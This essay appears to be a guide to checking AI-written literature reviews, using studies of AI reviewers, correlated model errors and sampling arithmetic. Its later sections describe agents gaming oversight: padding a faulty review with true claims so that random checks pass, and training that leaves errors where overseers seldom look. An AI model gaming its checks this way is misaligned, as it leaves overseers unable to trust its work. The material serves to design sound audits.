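A claim can pass all these checks and still rest on a weak study. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Tampered ML*, tested whether models can recognise a badly designed experiment. They collected 1,858 pairs of experiment plans. One plan in each pair came from a published machine-learning paper, and the other was a copy in which a language model had introduced a flaw, typically by changing about 2% of the text. The most common flaw was changing something else along with the thing being tested, so that nobody could tell which caused the result. The before-and-after study of the chatbot has a similar problem, because the pupils also had a term of lessons while they used it.

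The models had to pick the sounder plan in each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. Guessing would get both picks right 25% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got both right for 43% of the pairs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 for 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the pairs it agreed to answer. Human validators found about 86% of the pairs valid, so even a perfect judge might not score much above 90%. The researchers had also removed the pairs that several models found easy. The newest models are fairly good at this task and have improved quickly.

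Some of their remaining mistakes would matter to the official. Models sometimes preferred a flawed plan because it was more specific or followed common practice. One model favoured a plan that leaked information to the system being tested, on the grounds that the plan disclosed the leak. A checker might be just as lenient with a before-and-after study that describes its methods clearly. The official's checker would also have only one study, with no sound version to help it find the flaw.

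AI judges of whole reports make related mistakes. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), a test of such judges, attributes more than 30% of their errors on English-language scientific reports to knowledge gaps and sourcing failures.

### Conclusions that don't follow

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) reports discouraging results from an early test of whether AI reviewers notice bad reasoning. The researchers took 133 papers from AI conferences and had a language model break the link between their results and conclusions. Some edits turned a correlation into a cause or removed a condition from a claim, much as the homework review extends a finding from university students to all pupils. Others added an unsupported result to a conclusion, or weakened a result so that the conclusion no longer followed. For comparison, the researchers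 also made harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling.

The researchers gave all the versions to a dozen automatic reviewers. Edits that broke a paper's logic did not change the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive comments or the overall score significantly more than harmless edits did. The test did detect a large effect when the researchers added a comment about the flaw to each review and lowered the score themselves, but it might not have detected a reviewer that noticed one flaw in ten. Human annotators agreed only weakly about which edits had damaged a paper. The automatic reviewers used old models, including GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and Phi-4.

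Nobody seems to have repeated this exact test on newer models. In the closest study, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. The best combination, GPT-5.5 running in an open-source system called OpenAIReview, found 71.6% of them. Detection of faulty reasoning rose from 36.8% with a single prompt to 68.4% with OpenAIReview, which reads one passage at a time alongside a running summary of the paper's definitions and claims. This suggests a checker should compare a conclusion with specific earlier findings instead of reading the whole text once.

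Nguyen and colleagues counted an error as found if any comment identified it, while Dycke and Gurevych looked for a change in the review as a whole. A reviewer that mentions the fatal flaw in one of 19 comments would pass the first test but might fail the second. The closest evidence for literature reviews is the smoothing score, where AI judges agreed on which systems were best and worst but not on how badly each one overstated its conclusions.

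### Missing information

Litvak gave the ten psychology papers with planted errors to 11 AI systems or settings. The best, GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, caught 30. All 11 together caught 93, and the other seven were the deletions mentioned earlier. In one of these, Litvak had removed a paper's statements about planning the study in advance and reporting every measure. Without those statements, a reader couldn't rule out that the authors had tried many measures and reported only the ones that worked, but no system flagged this.

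A careful reader can notice such a gap because papers of this kind usually contain those statements. But nothing in the form of a literature review shows how many trials it should include, so an AI checker is very unlikely to find the two trials missing from the homework review unless it runs its own search.

### False alarms

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments, about 51 per paper, to get its 71 catches, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were correct. All the systems together produced 3,641 comments, including duplicates, so a reader who wanted all 93 catches would have had to sort through about 364 comments per paper.

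The individual comments that Nguyen and colleagues collected are also hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 made an average of 22 comments on papers that were weak by measures such as citations and reviewers' scores, and 16 on strong ones. When the researchers opened OpenAIReview to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. Most complaints were about false positives and trivial points.

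The most direct evidence on whether AI criticism is correct comes from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 45 scientists spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the journals' own human reviewers and from three AI models.

| | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
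|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more false criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. The comparison may favor the AI reviewers, because each could raise at most five points and so had reason to choose its strongest, while human reviews averaged almost nine. The scientists attributed most of the false criticisms to poor knowledge of a subfield's methods, losing track of long papers, and exaggerating minor problems.

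About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points were ones that no human had raised, and 82% of those were correct. An AI checker can therefore show the official real problems that a human reviewer would miss, but she should expect roughly one criticism in six to be wrong. This estimate comes from research papers, and the error rate could be higher or lower for literature reviews.

### Shared blind spots

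If a checker has learned from much the same data as the writer, it may accept the writer's mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show what determines how often this happens. Suppose two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. The share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

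The table gives some values for checkers with equal error rates.

| False claims each checker accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 4% |
| 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |

In this example, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 helps a little, while halving each checker's error rate helps much more. Gorbett and colleagues found the same pattern in 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to judge short factual claims from each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The official should therefore choose a second checker mainly for its accuracy, not because a different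 company made it.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to make more similar mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that nine leading AI judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. This implies a correlation of about 0.44 under the earlier formula for dependent sources.

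Models differ enough for a second one to be useful, but some errors are hard for all of them. In tests with planted errors, the six models that Nguyen and colleagues ran in OpenAIReview together found 83.3% of the errors, compared with 71.6% for the best one. If the models had missed errors independently, together they would have missed less than 1%, not 16.7%.

Checking whether models contradict themselves can expose some mistakes they share, even when the right answers are unknown. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their tests on models' written answers, after correcting for a tendency to say yes, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. It can't reveal the rest, because a model that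 accepts a false claim and rejects its opposite doesn't contradict itself.

People's mistakes seem to overlap less with AI models' mistakes than AI models' mistakes do with each other. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two AI reviewers made the same criticism in about 21% of the comparisons between their points, while two human reviewers did so in about 3% and a human and an AI in about 5%. In the study by Huang and colleagues, the experts at first misjudged 56 of the 143 hidden claims, and the AI checker misjudged 39. Both misjudged 16 of the same claims, close to the roughly 15 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The sample is small and most of its errors were planted, but the result suggests that a knowledgeable person can catch mistakes that a second AI checker would share with the first.

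## Dividing limited checking time

A knowledgeable person can catch mistakes that AI checkers share, but her time is limited. Suppose the education official has four hours for the homework review. Checking all 200 cited claims would take 10 to 85 hours, depending on how thorough she is. She will have to leave most of the review unchecked, so she needs a way to choose what to check.

People often check what is easiest to settle. In *From Verification Burden to Trusted Collaboration* (2025), Nogueira, Geyer and colleagues interviewed eight researchers who used AI in their academic writing. These researchers put much of their effort into confirming that cited papers existed, for instance by pasting titles into Google Scholar, and that summaries matched the originals. A similar pattern appeared in *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI systems that write up medical consultations. A panel of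 AI models confirmed 32.2% of suspected dose errors and 24.6% of suspected fabrications, but only 6.1% of suspected omissions. Anyone can look up a dose in the transcript, but confirming an omission means judging what the note should have contained. More of the suspected omissions may also have been false alarms. Still, an official who starts with whatever she can settle quickly could spend all four hours checking links and never search for the missing trials.

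### What a random sample shows

Suppose 10 of the 200 claims are wrong and the official checks some of the 200 at random. The first claim she checks has a 190 in 200 chance of being right. If it is right, the second has a 189 in 199 chance, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that she finds nothing wrong. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses this formula to study partial checks of AI-written text.

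| Wrong claims among the 200 | Chance that 20 random checks find none | Chance that 50 random checks find none |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 5% |
| 1 | 90% | 75% |

Fifty checks are a good test for widespread carelessness, but if the only wrong claim is a decisive one, the chance of finding it is one in four.

Bańka and Chudziak also calculate how much trust a clean sample deserves. If the official initially thinks the review is equally likely to contain one wrong claim or none, finding no errors in 50 claims raises her confidence that it contains none from 50% to 57%. To reach 90%, she would have to check 178 of the 200 claims.

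Extra true claims make this worse. Bańka and Chudziak built sets of claims from fact-checking datasets, put two false or unsupported claims in each, and checked five claims at random. Sets of 10 claims passed 22% of the time, and sets of 80 passed 88%. These rates follow almost automatically from the formula, because the datasets' labels served as a perfect checker. Still, they show that an agent can make a faulty review more likely to pass by adding true claims.

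Random checks are better for estimating an error rate. If 5 of 50 randomly chosen claims are wrong, the official's best guess is that 20 of the 200 are. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing whether staff understand the AI-produced research they are responsible for. It recommends choosing some audits at random so that an organisation can follow trends. It calculates that 17 random audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one failure if a quarter of the work would fail. If only 5% would fail, the chance drops to 58%.

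A sample of citations also misses uncited claims. In the AI-written reports that Han and colleagues examined, only 62.5% of the checkable claims had a citation. At that rate, a review with 200 cited claims would have about 120 uncited ones. The homework review's final sentence, about all pupils, has no citation, so a random sample of citations would not include it.

Financial auditors combine random and targeted checks. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, an auditor examines an item individually if relying on a sample would be too risky, such as when a single error could exceed the total error she can tolerate. She may sample the rest. Similarly, the official should check every decisive claim and a random sample of the others to estimate how careful the agent was with them.

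### When a check pays

The PCAOB justifies sampling by comparing the cost of examining everything with the consequences of a wrong decision. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) turns a similar comparison into a break-even rule. In its example, a reviewer checks a short financial brief with nine figures. Looking up each figure takes three minutes, so a full check takes 27. A wrong figure that reaches the client leads to ten hours, or 600 minutes, of lost time. If the brief has a probability q of containing a wrong figure, skipping the check loses an average of 600q minutes, so the full check saves time on average when q is greater than 27/600, or 4.5%.

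This assumes that a full check always finds the error. If it found only half of the errors, the threshold would double to 9%.

Under this rule, a decisive claim is worth checking at a much lower chance of error than a minor one. Suppose a wrong statement about how many parents approved of the chatbot would take the official ten minutes to correct later. A three-minute check is worthwhile only if the statement has more than a 30% chance of being wrong. A wrong figure for exam scores could lead the ministry to buy a useless product and waste, say, 1,000 hours of staff time. Even a 25-minute check of that figure is worthwhile if the chance of an error is above about 0.04%.

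Lijo tested how an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, would divide its effort. It reviewed drafts from a smaller Claude model, some of which had one planted wrong figure. The prompt stated the costs and the drafter's error rate. At a stated rate of 2%, three-quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 5%, just over half checked every figure, and at 10% or more, all did. Almost none checked only some of the figures, although partial checks had some value. In a separate test, the reviewer chose one figure to look up and found the planted error 32% of the time, about twice as often as a random lookup would have.

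The reviewer did much worse when given a false error rate. When 30% of the drafts were wrong but the prompt gave the rate as 3%, the reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews. A wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of the briefs, but in none when the reviewer knew the true rate. Skipping checks saved about 21 minutes per brief but added 135 minutes through later mistakes. Adding a warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

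The experiment tested one reviewer model, whose prompt stated the costs, and no people, so the official might behave quite differently. The arithmetic still applies to her, including the loss from trusting an agent too much. If a developer told her that its agent's briefs were almost never wrong, she would need to audit about 67 consecutive error-free briefs to be 95% confident that their error rate was below 4.5%.

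### Finding the decisive claims

Huang and colleagues rated claims on a five-level scale to decide which ones their experts should check. The top level contains "backbone" claims, which are essential to a report's argument and often appear in the title, abstract or conclusion. The next level contains claims that directly support a backbone claim, followed by background evidence, minor context and irrelevant text. One suggested division gives 40% of the checks to the top level, 35% to the next and none to the bottom. Within each level, the method favours claims that an AI checker has flagged as doubtful.

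The official can test a claim's importance by crossing it out and asking whether the conclusion still stands. She should also cross out claims in groups. The homework review reports three gains in scores, and its conclusion might survive the loss of any one of them but not all three. If she tested them only one at a time, she could decide that none was important.

She also has to look for claims that the review relies on without stating them or citing a source. Two examples are that what helps older students also helps eight-year-olds, and that the studies it cites are representative of those that exist.

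Checking the sources behind one central claim can reveal serious problems with the evidence. *Against Moral Panic and Citation Fiction* (Arandjelović, 2026) examines a commentary on the Enhanced Games, a sporting event that would allow performance-enhancing drugs. The commentary called the long-term medical risks "well documented" and cited six sources. Four appeared to be invented, one was more than 40 years old, and one did not support the claim. The check discredited the commentary's evidence but did not show that its claim was false, and Arandjelović agrees that such drugs can be dangerous.

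### A four-hour check of the homework review

The following procedure is only an illustration. Nobody has tested it, the times are guesses, and the example suits it because the review contains exactly the faults the steps are meant to find.

| Step | Minutes | Fault it finds |
|---|---|---|
| Map the conclusion to its decisive claims | 30 | None yet |
| Appraise their sources | 45 | A weak study with a lot of weight |
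| Compare claims with the cited passages | 60 | 0.04 reported as 0.4 |
| Run an independent search | 70 | Two missing trials |
| Judge the inference | 20 | A result from older students applied to all pupils |
| Combine the verdicts | 15 | |

Before she checks anything, the official writes down that she would buy the chatbot if she had good evidence that it raises exam scores in schools by at least 0.1 standard deviations. Setting the standard first makes it harder to adjust it to fit what she finds. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, likewise has the person in charge state the claims and the conditions for accepting them before checking begins.

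Her map has three cited claims: the chatbot raised scores at one school, secondary pupils gained 0.4 standard deviations, and university students gained 0.3. It also includes the two unstated assumptions, about younger children and missing studies. If she had instead spent the four hours checking citations at random, at three minutes each, she would have covered 80 of the 200, with a 40% chance of checking the one for the 0.4 gain.

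She then spends 15 minutes on the methods of each of the three studies. A full ROBINS-I assessment of the before-and-after study would not fit into her afternoon. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* reports that the tool can take seven hours per study at first and three with practice. She instead asks a few simpler questions, such as whether the study had a comparison group, how the researchers assigned people to groups, how many participants dropped out, who funded the study, and whether the journal has retracted the paper. She could miss subtle flaws this way, but the answers show that the before-and-after study cannot support the claim that the chatbot raised scores. She records the other two studies as sound randomised trials.

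Next she compares the three claims with the studies' results, allowing ten minutes for each. Two match, and the figure in the third should be 0.04. She spends another half hour on ten other citations that she picks with a random number generator. Suppose all ten match. If a quarter of the citations were wrong, a sample of ten would contain no errors only about 6% of the time, so the agent's error rate is probably lower than that. But if 5% were wrong, the sample would contain no errors 60% of the time.

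The search takes longest because the official has to look outside the review. The same point appears in the PCAOB's sampling standard for company accounts. Auditors who sample recorded sales will never find an unrecorded one, so they start from shipping documents instead. The official starts from a library database, where she tries terms such as "automated formative feedback" and looks for results that contradict the review. She finds the two trials after 40 minutes. They are now decisive too, so she spends the other half hour on their methods and results. Both trials are sound and found almost no effect.

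A quick search often works but can fail. *Combining abbreviated literature searches with single-reviewer screening* compared nine rapid reviews with full Cochrane reviews on three topics. Seven would have led to the same conclusion. The other two, both on the public health topic, would have led to no conclusion because the shorter searches left too little information. If the official had found no missing trials, she should have recorded that she found none in 40 minutes, which is a weaker claim than that none exist.

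To judge the inference, she returns to the review's own account, including the 0.4, and assumes it is all correct. Even then, gains among teenagers and university students would not establish a gain for eight-year-olds. Knowing about the other faults could make her judge the inference more harshly, so she may prefer to do this step right after the map, before she opens any source.

She now has separate verdicts on the sources, citations, selection and inference. She uses them to rebuild the evidence, setting aside the before-and-after study, correcting the 0.4 and adding the missing trials. Averaging the verdicts would make little sense, because two well-run trials do not compensate for two missing ones. She reaches the same answer as the corrected GRADE rating and decides not to buy the chatbot, because it makes little or no difference to secondary pupils' exam scores and probably little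 to eight-year-olds'.

She could have rejected the review after two and a quarter hours, when she knew its only sound evidence of a substantial gain came from university students. But the missing trials might have shown a large gain in schools. She needed the search to find out whether the chatbot works and whether the review was reliable.

### Would an expert do better without the form?

An expert might use the four hours better by just reading the review. A specialist in educational technology could already know about the missing trials, and might find a gain of 0.4 suspiciously large. Formal assessments are slow. Lunny, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the methodological quality and risk of bias in 200 systematic reviews*, found that assessors took a median of 51 minutes per review with AMSTAR 2 and 64 minutes with ROBIS. Good practice requires two independent assessors, which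 doubles the work. Most of the reviews did badly, with 73% rated low or critically low by AMSTAR 2 and 81% at high risk of bias by ROBIS. Much of that time would therefore go into confirming a rating the official could have guessed.

This is a strong argument against completing a full checklist for every AI-written review, but a weaker one against the four-hour check, where nearly all the time goes to reading, comparing and searching. An expert would have to do most of that too, and writing down four verdicts takes only a few minutes. The separate verdicts also show the official what needs fixing, which a single low rating would not.

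Expertise does not fully replace a method either, since the specialists in Huang and colleagues' study misjudged many claims in their own fields. They paid the most attention to the first few claims, which is a reason to put the decisive claims first.

Still, separate ratings are sometimes not worth the time. If little depends on a review, the break-even rule may justify only a careful reading. If the official can get four hours from a specialist, she could hand over the map of decisive claims and let the specialist decide how to use the time. Nobody has measured whether separate ratings would work better.

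### Errors where reviewers seldom look

The UK AI Security Institute argues that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people miss. If so, training on ratings from overseers who always check the same kinds of claims, such as the main ones, could produce agents that get those claims right and make their mistakes elsewhere. This could happen without any agent intending to deceive. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI answers, found that evaluators were more satisfied with longer answers that had more references, even when the quality was questionable, and that they missed some factual errors.

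Unpredictable checks are a partial answer, because an agent cannot learn which ten claims a random number generator will pick. Auditors must also vary what they test. The PCAOB's *AS 2301* suggests examining items normally too small to attract attention, changing the timing, and arriving unannounced. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) describes hidden random reviews of work that the usual checker did not flag, which reveal what that checker missed. Checking existing claims will not reveal omissions, so the official should also vary her searches, perhaps by picking a minor question from the review at random and looking for studies on it.

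Ten random checks are weak protection in a single review, but a ministry that commissioned 50 reviews would make 500 such checks, and would find about 25 errors if 5% of the claims were wrong. It could then see where an agent's errors tend to occur and move its targeted checks there. It could also report the errors to the developer or switch to another agent.

Harsher penalties might reduce errors less than one would expect. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* draws on inspection games, in which one side decides whether to work carefully and the other decides whether to inspect. In equilibrium, a larger penalty leads to fewer inspections, while the share of sound work depends only on what the inspector gains and loses by inspecting. With Lijo's figures, if more than 4.5% of briefs had errors, reviewers would check everything, and the agent would have a reason to take more care. If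 fewer did, reviewers would stop checking, and the agent could become careless again. The error rate would settle around 4.5% whatever the penalty.

If a full check took 9 minutes instead of 27, the break-even rate would fall to 1.5%. This assumes that agents respond to inspections, which they will do only if the results affect their training. Even if they don't, faster checks would help the official, because she could do more of them in four hours. An agent could save her time by showing the relevant table of results beside each decisive claim, with a link so that she can confirm the table is genuine.
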